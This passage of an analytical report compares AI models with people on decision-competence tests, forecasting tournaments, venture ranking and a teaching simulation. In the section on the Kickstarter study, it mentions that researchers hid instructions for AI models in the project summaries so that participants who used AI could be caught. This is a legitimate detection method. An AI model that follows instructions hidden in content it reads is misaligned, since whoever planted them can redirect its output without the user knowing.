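The battery's overall score correlates at 0.61 with Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. The two share about 37% of their variation, more than four times as much as the battery shares with the misfortunes. Blacksmith, Behrend and colleagues (2019) conclude in *General Mental Ability and Decision-Making Competence* that the battery's scores are largely indistinguishable from general mental ability. They recommend treating decision-making competence as an acquired skill rather than an underlying trait.

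In their 2020 review, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues suggest that the battery measures more than intelligence, because the link between scores and misfortunes remains after controlling for intelligence and some tasks depend on intelligence less than others. Older people did worse than younger people at applying decision rules but better at resisting sunk costs, perhaps because they had learned from experience to stop pursuing things that were failing. Abstract reasoning usually declines with age, so resisting sunk costs must also depend on something else.

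That argument works well for sunk costs but less well for the overall score. When Parker and colleagues analysed what the six tasks had in common at age 30, applying decision rules was by far the most closely related to the common element, at 0.84, compared with 0.31 for sunk costs and 0.17 for confidence. The common element may therefore be mostly the kind of reasoning that intelligence tests already measure. An employer who already uses an intelligence test would probably learn only a little more from the battery.

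### Self-reports and ordinary mishaps

People may forget a foreclosure or be too embarrassed to mention it. The researchers reply that the battery scores people's answers, not their ratings of their own decisions, so a habit of self-flattery could not easily improve both their test scores and their reported outcomes. They were also surprised by how many misfortunes people admitted. Random forgetting would make the measured correlation too small, but it would be too large if high scorers are more reluctant to admit failures. The mothers' reports of delinquency avoid this problem, although their timing is a problem. The researchers would like independent records to confirm some of the outcomes.

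The result also failed to replicate in a group of professionals. Geisler and Allwood (2015), in *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, gave five of the six tasks and most of the inventory to 111 Swedish social workers. No task correlated significantly with the inventory. People who described themselves as procrastinators reported more misfortunes (a correlation of 0.40), and those who rated their own emotional skills highly reported fewer (0.32). All three measures are self-reports, so a general tendency to be hard on oneself could explain part of the pattern.

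Only 15% of the social workers invited completed the full study. Geisler and Allwood also analyzed each task separately instead of using one overall score, which makes a weak relationship harder to detect. They suggest that the battery may be less useful in high-performing groups, whose members differ less in these skills. If so, the battery would be a poor way to choose between candidates for chief executive, who have already passed many rounds of selection.

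Missing a flight is also very different from deciding whether to enter a foreign market. The battery gives people their options, and Parker and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out how people structure a decision, because this was hard to test in a standard way. For the coffee-machine firm, structuring the decision would include thinking of options such as licensing the design or trying one city first.

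Another problem with using the inventory as a model for strategy is that it counts only bad outcomes. Someone who never borrows money avoids foreclosure but may never own a house. If a company's directors were scored in the same way, they would be safest turning down every new venture, including the good ones. The researchers have called for a matching list of good outcomes, which would give some credit for risks that paid off.

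### Other batteries

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published a broader set of tests, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, in 2016. Their research also covers habits of thought. *Real-World Correlates of Performance on Heuristics and Biases Tasks*, for example, included measures of open-mindedness and superstition alongside reasoning problems and choices between money now and money later. An earlier study by Stanovich and colleagues linked better performance on decision tasks to fewer school suspensions. Like the misfortunes studied in Pittsburgh, suspensions are life outcomes far removed from strategy.

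Scores on rationality tests of this kind also correlate with intelligence. Burgoyne, Hambrick and Engle (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people tests of both and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between the underlying abilities. They concluded that rationality and intelligence are strongly related but distinct, although only some of the rationality tests seemed to reflect a common ability.

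Employers often use situational judgement tests to select managers. Candidates read about a problem at work, such as two departments fighting over a budget, and choose the best of several responses. These problems look more like a manager's job than the questions about DVD players do. But experts usually decide which answer is right, so a candidate can score well by agreeing with them even when they are wrong. The usual check on the tests is whether high scorers later get good ratings from their supervisors, but those ratings may be a poor measure of decisions whose results take ten years to appear.

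### Giving the tests to language models

Researchers have begun to give parts of these batteries to AI models. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included framing and sunk-cost tasks from the 2007 battery in a much larger set of tests. GPT-4o and the other advanced models tested were much less prone than people to most decision biases. But when copies of the same model played economic games against one another, most models did worse than people. This is partly because the scoring treats betraying the other player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma as the rational choice, so a cooperative model loses points.

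The models in that study are now old, and newer ones would probably answer the DVD question easily. A high score could also come from memory, since the battery is free to download and Zhou and colleagues warn that models may have seen similar questionnaires in training. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) adds a step that the battery lacks. In some versions of its task, a model chooses up to four of seven information cards to read before it picks an option, so researchers can also see which information it selects.

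A model's score may not be comparable with human scores. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that a test calibrated on people may not measure the same thing in a model, even if the model can answer every question. Good internal consistency doesn't rule out this problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models took a standard personality questionnaire. They tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people, even where internal consistency looked healthy. The decision battery is less vulnerable to this problem because most of its tasks have right answers or check for consistency.

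Some of its questions still make no sense for a model. For example, the social-norms task asks how many out of 100 people "your age" would excuse stealing, but a model has no age. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) recommends checking that a test's scores match a model's actual behaviour before interpreting them. The Decision Outcomes Inventory cannot provide that check because it asks about experiences a model has never had, such as renting a flat or catching a plane. The correlation of 0.29 among people in Pittsburgh therefore gives a client no reason to expect better advice from a model with a higher score.

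## AI systems in forecasting tournaments

A forecasting tournament can test people and AI systems on the same questions with the same scoring rule. A model cannot have memorised the answers, because nobody knew them when it made its forecasts. Two contests have compared AI systems with highly skilled people since 2024: ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, which belongs to the forecasting website Metaculus. The skilled people were ahead in both during 2025. By the summer of 2026, neither contest showed a reliable difference between the two groups.

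### How ForecastBench works

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Software generates the other half, called dataset questions, by filling in templates with published data such as share prices and economic statistics.

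The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered one round in July 2024. The leading AI systems answered later rounds, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the price was 80%, a forecaster said 70%, and the event happened. The forecaster's squared error is 0.09 and the market's is 0.04, so the adjusted score is 0.05. A negative average means the forecaster did better than the market. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code and data, Dominus (2026) reports that the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that had resolved, compared with 0.1003 for the market, which gives them an average adjusted score of −0.0173.

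This adjustment works only if beating the market by a given margin was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, the same margin now takes more skill, and the comparison understates the skill of the newer AI systems.

The leaderboard uses a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and someone who always says 50% scores 50. For market questions, the institute first adds the average squared error of market prices across all questions to the adjusted score. That average changes as more questions resolve, so the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. Comparing an AI system's August index with the superforecasters' April index would be a mistake.

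### The claim of parity

In October 2025, superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* In April 2026, superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, with a p-value of 0.41. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.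 Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. In early results for dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, but the institute considers those questions unusually well suited to language models because they reward looking up a lot of data.

A high p-value is weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good, because a test on this many questions could easily miss a small real lead for superforecasters. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better, and warns that they may shift as more questions resolve. It last questioned superforecasters in 2024 and acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

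Good Judgment's main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the Forecasting Research Institute compared constantly improving machines with an old snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, and teamwork improved accuracy in the original tournaments. The objection is valid, since nobody knows how a team of superforecasters would have done on the 2026 questions, but the benchmark is the median of 39 people, which already has some of the advantages of a group. One reader complained to the institute about this advantage, because its 2025 comparison set a single model against a crowd. That complaint doesn't apply to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

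### Bots against professionals

FutureEval avoids the problem of an old baseline by recruiting people each season. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 season, in which automated forecasters (bots) answered 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals with excellent records on the site answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

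Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not decide which bots were on it. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The score on each question was

100 × ln(b/p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the bots put an event at 70% and the professionals at 80%, the bots score −13 if it happens and +41 if it does not. Zero means the teams did equally well. The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

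| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1, implied by p = 0.935 |

An average of −20 means that where the professionals gave 70% to what happened, the bots typically gave about 57%. At −0.26, the bots would have given 69.8%. The professionals still led in the summer, but by too little to show who is better. The interval also includes a lead of about six points for either side.

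In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professional forecasters were beating AI systems every season "by a large margin". In the spring and summer results that Metaculus published afterwards, that margin had almost disappeared.

In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the totals were nearly even. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. The bot team was behind in spring on yes/no and multiple-choice questions but ahead by 3.47 points on numeric questions, though there were only 27 of those.

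### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a Cup that any person or bot can enter. In September 2025, a system called Mantic ranked eighth of 549 in that summer's Cup, the first time a bot had reached the top ten. The Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) quotes a Metaculus engineer who was cautious about the result because there were only 60 questions and most contestants were amateurs.

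Bots did better still in 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a system from the company Preseen came third in the spring Cup. On 20 August, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup, which was still running, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes these results as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

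A high rank in the Cup can be less impressive than it sounds, because many contestants answer only some of the questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses, one of the site's simple bots ranked 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. Preseen's third place is more impressive, since only two contestants of any kind were ahead of it.

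### How a system produces a forecast

The top entries are usually language models with additional software around them. One FutureEval question asked whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March 2026. The institute's description of Cassi's system shows how the system would handle such a question.

The system first writes smaller questions and search queries. For the OpenAI question, these might include whether the company had hired banks and how long other companies took to file after hiring theirs. It then retrieves recent documents and removes any that are outdated or irrelevant. Several models read the remaining documents and make their own forecasts. Finally, another model examines their reasoning and produces a single probability.

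Under the instructions for Metaculus's simple bots, the model reads a summary of the news, then writes down how much time is left and what the outcome will be if nothing changes. It then describes one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The instructions include a reminder to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The model states a probability only after these steps. The bot repeats the whole process five times and combines the probabilities.

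Some systems also adjust the combined forecast. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes one from Bridgewater, an investment firm, in which a supervising model reconciles differing forecasts from several models. A statistical step then corrects the models' tendency to stay too close to 50%. The Good Judgment Project similarly pushed its combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

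It is hard to tell which of these steps matters most. In all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus compared, the version of the model that did more reasoning before answering scored higher. Changing the search service made no clear difference. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, so the extra software has probably become more important. Simply adding more bots doesn't help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten.

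AI systems have a clear advantage over people in speed. De Neufville estimates that a model can do research that would take him a week in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

### Can anyone beat the market price?

For its market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. The superforecasters had this price too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." An entrant could get a respectable score by submitting the provided price unchanged.

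Dominus tested how many of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions improved on the market. For each entry, Dominus calculated the average adjusted score, then redrew the entry's questions at random 2,000 times and recalculated the average each time. If nearly all of the recalculated averages were worse than the market's, the entry's loss to the market was probably not due to an unlucky set of questions. With 527 tests, some entries will look good or bad by luck, so Dominus applied a correction designed to keep false findings to about 5% of all findings. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market, and none were significantly better.

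The two that came closest to beating it were Cassi's system, with an average adjusted score of −0.0220, and the superforecasters, with −0.0173. Taken alone, both results would be significant, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. But a lone winner among 527 entries would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to remain significant after the correction. Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for topping the leaderboard, which may have been partly luck.

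The headline finding also slightly overstates how badly the entries did. Dominus writes that the 442 lost to the price they were shown, but the calculation uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. Where both prices are known, the later one is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. An entry could therefore improve on the price it was shown and still lose to the later one. Dominus estimates that 75% of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price. That comparison has no significance test, but it uses a price that entrants could have copied.

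The market is also hard to beat because half of these questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If the price is 3% and the event doesn't happen, the market's squared error is 0.0009, so even a perfect forecaster gains almost nothing. Most of the room for improvement is on the less certain questions.

An AI system can therefore match superforecasters without clearly beating the market. The institute's test compares AI systems with people, and Dominus compares each of them with the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters have nearly the same average, slightly better than the market's, but neither has answered enough questions to rule out luck after the correction. Forecasters who stay close to the market price will also tend to get similar scores, even if they know little that the price doesn't already reflect.

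It is less clear how well the AI systems forecast without the market price. ForecastBench ran its own simpler models with and without it. Their Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. In an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. These models evidently depended heavily on the price, though a close match does not prove copying, since any sensible forecast will be near the price when an outcome is almost settled. Nobody has published the same experiment for the leading systems, which can search for their own evidence.

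A forecast that is less accurate than the market price may still add information to it. Bridgewater's system did worse than heavily traded prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market price beat the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a June 2026 preprint from the little-known group Vaticinus Research, found that frontier models added almost nothing to the price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in their one round. The two results may differ because Bridgewater built a specialised system.

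Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The AI system matched the market and, according to its written explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% for a time. The superforecasters were right, but when an event happens, a forecast of 100% improves on one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score. It would take many such decisions to show that the superforecasters had seen something the market had missed.

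### Using the forecasts to choose

Parity is useful to a decision maker even if AI systems never become more accurate than people. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. The coffee-machine firm could hardly afford that every time it had a question about a rival's next product or a change in import duties. With an AI system, it could ask a hundred such questions and update the answers every week. De Neufville expects this to matter more than further gains in accuracy, because people making a decision also need to know why something is likely and what would change that.

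The firm's questions would be harder than most of those in the tournaments, though. No market puts a price on the chance that the firm's entry would provoke a price war, so a system that relies on market prices would lose much of that help. The results of entering might take five years to appear, while the FutureEval questions resolved within months. The firm would also need a conditional forecast for each option, and the experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems were still worse at those than top superforecasters.

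AI systems and people can also make the same mistake. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%. AI solved one within months. A firm that consulted both might have been reassured by their agreement.

An adviser can forecast accurately and still overlook the best option. Suppose a firm is considering entering a neighbouring country's market, and there is a 30% chance that the country will raise import duties within six months. If the firm enters, it gains 50 when duties stay the same and loses 40 when they rise, so entering is worth 23 on average. Licensing the design to a local maker would earn 30 either way. Two advisers both give the 30% forecast, but one recommends entering, because staying out earns nothing, and the other suggests licensing. The second recommendation is worth 7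 more to the firm on average, but both advisers get the same Brier score.

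## AI models and investors ranking new ventures before the outcome is known

Forecasters in contests such as ForecastBench estimate the probability of an event, but an investor with a hundred proposals and money for five mainly needs to know which proposals are better than the rest. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested people and AI models on this kind of choice in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They used products that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to help make a new product and usually receive one in return.

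### From 30 projects to a ranking

The 30 projects, which included a modular vacuum cleaner and an app for finding basketball games, were American technology ventures with funding goals of at least $10,000. All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised their results. People and models made their forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers posted the forecasts in a public archive before they knew the results.

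Everyone read the same summaries of about 500 words. These described the product, the team and the risks, but left out the venture's name, the money raised so far and the backers' comments. The models and the managers compared two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more.

Thirty projects make 435 pairs. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. Each project appeared in 58 of these comparisons, and the researchers ranked the projects by number of wins.

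Reversing the order matters because a model may favour whichever option it reads first. In an earlier study, *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (2025), Doshi, Bell and colleagues had older AI models compare business models in both orders. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, GPT-4 Turbo picked the same winner both times in 80.9% of pairs, but Claude 2 did so in only 42.2%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, and always picking the first option would give 0%. If a model picks the first option in both orders, each project gets one win, so neither benefits from the bias.

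### The managers and the investors

The 346 managers were employed Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All said they had experience of evaluating business alternatives. Each judged only three pairs, for $7.50 and a chance of a bonus. The researchers combined their answers into one ranking, so the result is weak evidence of how well any single manager would have done. To catch people using AI, the researchers hid instructions in the summaries for AI models to use certain words. They also excluded people who pasted in their answers or typed faster than 100 words a minute.

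The three investors were students or recent graduates of a leading American MBA programme, with experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting. They worked from printed summaries during a recorded video call, without AI or search engines. Each received $400, and the most accurate received another $400.

The investors ranked all 30 projects at once, whereas the models compared two at a time. Csaszar and colleagues chose paired comparisons for the models because ranking everything at once is prone to error. Some of the models' advantage over the investors may therefore come from the easier method.

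### How well they did

The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which shows how closely a predicted order matches the actual one. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 on average for a random order, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, it equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of projects and d is the gap between a project's predicted and actual rank. Suppose an investor ranks five projects and swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four projects are one place out, so the squared gaps add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. A colleague who swaps only the first and the last has two gaps of 4, and gets −0.6. More of the colleague's projects are in the right place, but the best one is at the bottom.

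The table also gives the share of pairs in the right order, and the money raised by each forecaster's top five projects as a share of what the true top five raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
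| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

With 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be luck, so neither the managers nor the weakest investor did reliably better than guessing. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Luck probably helped Gemini more than the best investor, because Gemini was the best of 19 models and the investor was the best of three people. However, the average correlation for all 19 models was 0.51, slightly higher than the best investor's.

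Csaszar and colleagues say in places that the best investor ranked about 60% of pairs correctly. Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, likewise reports three out of five. The figure in the detailed results is 67%, which is also what one would expect from a correlation of 0.45.

The managers scored 85% in the last column despite ranking the projects poorly, mostly because of two projects. The computer-control ring raised $481,926 and the vacuum cleaner $428,684, together 78% of what the top five raised. Anyone who put both in their top five scored at least 78%, and anyone who missed the ring could score at most 62%. The managers evidently picked both, and the best investor missed at least one. An investor would care a great deal about that difference, but two projects are too few to show who is better at finding big successes.

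### Crowds, and people combined with models

Combining forecasts improved accuracy in the earlier tournaments but hardly helped here. The three best models together had a correlation of about 0.69, and Gemini with the best investor had 0.67, both below Gemini's 0.74 alone. Larger groups of models, people or both also did worse than Gemini alone. The only combination that did better was Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, at 0.77, and that gain could easily be due to chance.

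Csaszar calls this an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgment to a better model makes the result worse. Averaging in a much weaker forecaster can do that. But nobody knew before the results that Gemini would come first, and a firm can average forecasts without knowing which forecaster is best. When the researchers tested the models again on 26 later projects, GPT-5-high scored 0.69 and Gemini 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini fell from 0.71 to 0.49. The useful comparison for a firm is therefore between the average and the model it would have chosen in advance. The researchers also combined finished rankings, so they did not test what happens when an investor and a model discuss a project before deciding.

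Running the same model many times doesn't help much either, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. If n runs have an average correlation of r with one another, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent runs. Ten runs with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1. In a test of four models on the second set of projects, averaging ten runs slightly improved three of them and lowered the fourth, Llama 3.1-8b, from 0.46 to 0.30.

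### Which models did best

Csaszar and colleagues checked whether three standard AI tests predicted success in the tournament. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, predicted success. A model that scored one standard deviation higher on the exam had a correlation about 0.08 higher, and exam scores accounted for about a third of the variation between models. Scores on tests of academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and programming (LiveCodeBench) did not reliably predict success.

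The researchers take this as a sign that foresight depends more on reasoning across fields than on knowing facts. That is plausible, but the sample was only 19 models, five of them versions of GPT-5. Some models were also clear exceptions. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored twice as high on the exam as its chat model but did worse in the tournament, and the Claude models ranked near the bottom despite strong scores on most tests.

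### Agreement with expert judges

Earlier studies mostly checked whether models' judgments matched experts', because that comparison takes days, while waiting to see how ventures turn out can take years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to score 138 business plans from a startup competition. Three to five investors had already scored each plan on the same ten criteria. The correlation between the model's scores and the investors' average was 0.52. Among the criteria, the correlation was highest for the financial plan and lowest for innovation.

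GPT-3.5 agreed more with the investors' average score (0.51) than the investors did with one another (0.25 on a related measure). This comparison favors the model because an average is less noisy than one person's score. If the correlation between two investors is 0.25, one more investor's scores should correlate at about 0.38 with the average of four, and a second panel of four should correlate at about 0.57. GPT-3.5 therefore probably predicted the panel's average better than one extra investor would, but slightly less well than a second panel would.

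Doshi and colleagues told several AI models to take roles such as founder or investor, combined many of their comparisons into rankings, and compared these with experts' rankings. The rank correlations were 0.46 for 60 business models written by AI and 0.72 for 60 that people had entered in a competition. Nobody had launched the AI-written businesses, so there were no results to show whether the experts or the AI models had ranked them better.

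High agreement with experts may only mean that a model shares their mistakes. A model that copied the weakest investor in the Kickstarter tournament would have agreed perfectly with an expert but had a correlation of 0.04 with the money raised. A test of agreement also penalizes a model for noticing something the experts miss. The best models' correlations with the investors were only between about 0.2 and 0.58, so such a test would have made them look mediocre.

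Experts also disagree, so it is unclear whose opinion a model should match. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts differed substantially in their detailed scores for business ideas, and that AI judges matched an expert more closely when given that expert's earlier scores. Such matching is useful for predicting what a particular investor will fund, but it doesn't show which ideas would succeed.

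Scott, Shu and Lubynsky found that experts as a group had some ability to predict which ventures would be commercially viable, so a model's agreement with a good panel is some evidence of skill. Unlike the Kickstarter tournament, though, such agreement can't show that the model is better than the panel.

### Was it strategic foresight?

Csaszar and colleagues compared the models with people and with chance, but not with a simple rule. Thirteen of the 30 projects were physical products, and 17 were apps, websites or other software. The eight that raised the most were all physical. Ranking every physical product above all the software would have correctly ordered 192 of the 221 pairs that contained one of each. Guessing at random on the remaining pairs would bring the expected accuracy to 69% of all pairs, slightly better than the best investor. The rule's rank correlation is 0.63.

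A rule chosen after seeing the results can easily fit them, but this one also gets 0.58 on the second set of projects. The models' lead over people may therefore come largely from knowing that apps tend to do badly on Kickstarter. The researchers also told the models, but not the managers, to act as crowdfunding experts. The best models beat the rule by 0.11, but with so few projects that lead could easily be luck. Knowing what sells on Kickstarter is useful to an investor, but it is much narrower than strategic foresight.

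Early fundraising totals are a less likely explanation. The forecasters could not see them, but GPT-5-high wrote the summaries from printouts of the live campaign pages. The researchers told it to leave out the figures, and their published example contains none, though it might still have written more confidently about a campaign that was doing well. People and models read the same summaries, so both could have used such a hint. Most campaigns had also been open for weeks, and three closed on 1 or 2 November, during the forecasting period. The forecasters were therefore partly estimating money that had already been raised, which is easier than predicting how a market will change over several years.

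Money pledged is also a poor measure of business success. An app for checking animal welfare attracted $13,172 and ranked above a 3D-printing project with $12,869. But the 3D-printing project passed its $10,000 goal, while the app missed its $25,000 goal and received none of its pledges, because Kickstarter collects money only for campaigns that reach their goal. Even a funded team may spend more on making the product than it raised.

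Stanko and Henard (2017) found in *Toward a better understanding of crowdfunding, openness and the consequences for innovation* that the number of backers predicted a product's later success in the market, but the amount raised did not. Their evidence came from more than 200 Kickstarter teams, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Crowdfunding Influences Innovation*. The tournament ranked projects by the amount raised.

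Some other tests score predictions against later outcomes. *PHBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict from a product's online launch if the company will raise a Series A, usually its first large round of venture capital. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) had models predict which founders would succeed. The base rate was 1.9%. Founders picked by the model DeepSeek-V3 succeeded at more than six times that rate, and those backed by leading venture firms at 2.9 times. But these founders had already succeeded or failed, so a model might have recognised some of them even from anonymous profiles. Venture firms also have to persuade founders to take their money, which a model does not have to do.

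The people in the Kickstarter tournament were also a fairly undemanding benchmark. Managers recruited online for a 15-minute task differ from partners at a venture firm, and three investors are too few to represent the profession. Csaszar is careful about comparisons with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. "We are not saying that the 'chess moment' has arrived," he told Smelser, partly because strategy has no recognised champion to beat.

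### Picking a venture and planning one

In the tournament, forecasters compared finished proposals and predicted which would raise more money. A founder also has to decide what to sell, to whom and at what price. A model might correctly predict that a basketball app will raise less than a vacuum cleaner, but be unable to suggest how to improve the app. Some strategy scholars argue that this creative work depends on new theories about what customers might want, which models trained on past text may struggle to produce. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results do not refute this, since they tested only how well proposals were evaluated.

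Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim came closer to testing the creative part. They took ten business plans from applicants to a European startup accelerator, gave GPT-3.5 each applicant's description of the problem, and asked it to write the rest of the plan. Then 250 people with investment experience rated one version of each plan without knowing who had written it. On average, they rated the AI versions 0.14 standard deviations higher than the applicants' versions and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator.

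GPT-3.5's plans scored higher than the originals only where the accelerator had rejected the applicant. They gained most on writing and execution (0.23 standard deviations each), even though the researchers had corrected the applicants' spelling and grammar to make the comparison fairer. They gained almost nothing on innovation (0.02). The ratings are again expert opinions, and nobody started the businesses that GPT-3.5 had planned.

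## AI models running a company in a teaching simulation

In a business simulation, a player carries out a plan and deals with the results, whereas the models in the Kickstarter study only ranked finished proposals. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a popular teaching simulation, and compared them with 249 MBA students.

The player manages a fictional battery maker for eight simulated years. At first, about 80% of its revenue comes from an established type of battery and 20% from supercapacitors, a new technology that suits few customers. Around the fourth year, foreign competitors push down prices for the established battery, and even a good manager can only limit the damage. Supercapacitor sales can grow very quickly, but only after several years of steady research spending, and there is never enough research money for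 everything.

### One year at the battery company

At the start of each year, a program sends the model the information a student would see on screen, including sales, profits, market news, the performance of both technologies, the research budget, and what each of three customer groups wants. The model replies with 14 numbers and an explanation of its reasoning. Two of the numbers are sales forecasts, two are prices, and ten divide the research money among five kinds of improvement for each technology, such as faster recharging or cheaper production. If the numbers exceed the budget, the model gets up to three chances to correct them. The simulation then works out the year's sales, profits and technical progress, which become the starting point for the next year.

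The sales forecasts also limit research spending, which in the version the students played can be at most 3% of forecast revenue. Raising a forecast from $200 million to $300 million therefore raises the limit from $6 million to $9 million. But the player loses the job if unit sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, if they fall more than 20% short for more than three years, or if the company loses money three years in a row. A player who keeps forecasting $300 million and selling $200 million can spend more on research for a while but will eventually lose the job.

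### Hiding the names

Many models have probably read advice on how to win Back Bay Battery. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win it, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. For the test, they therefore rewrote the briefing and replaced every identifying name. The company became EnergyCo, the established battery became the AeroBond Matrix, and the supercapacitor became the Quantum Storage Cell. When they asked the same six models about the EnergyCo simulation, four made up a simulation and two said they didn't know it.

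The new name alone evidently doesn't lead models to recall the old advice. But a model partway through the exercise also sees an old technology in decline and a new one that needs patience, and it might recognise the story. Still, memory is unlikely to explain the study's most surprising result, because some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

### Scores for models and students

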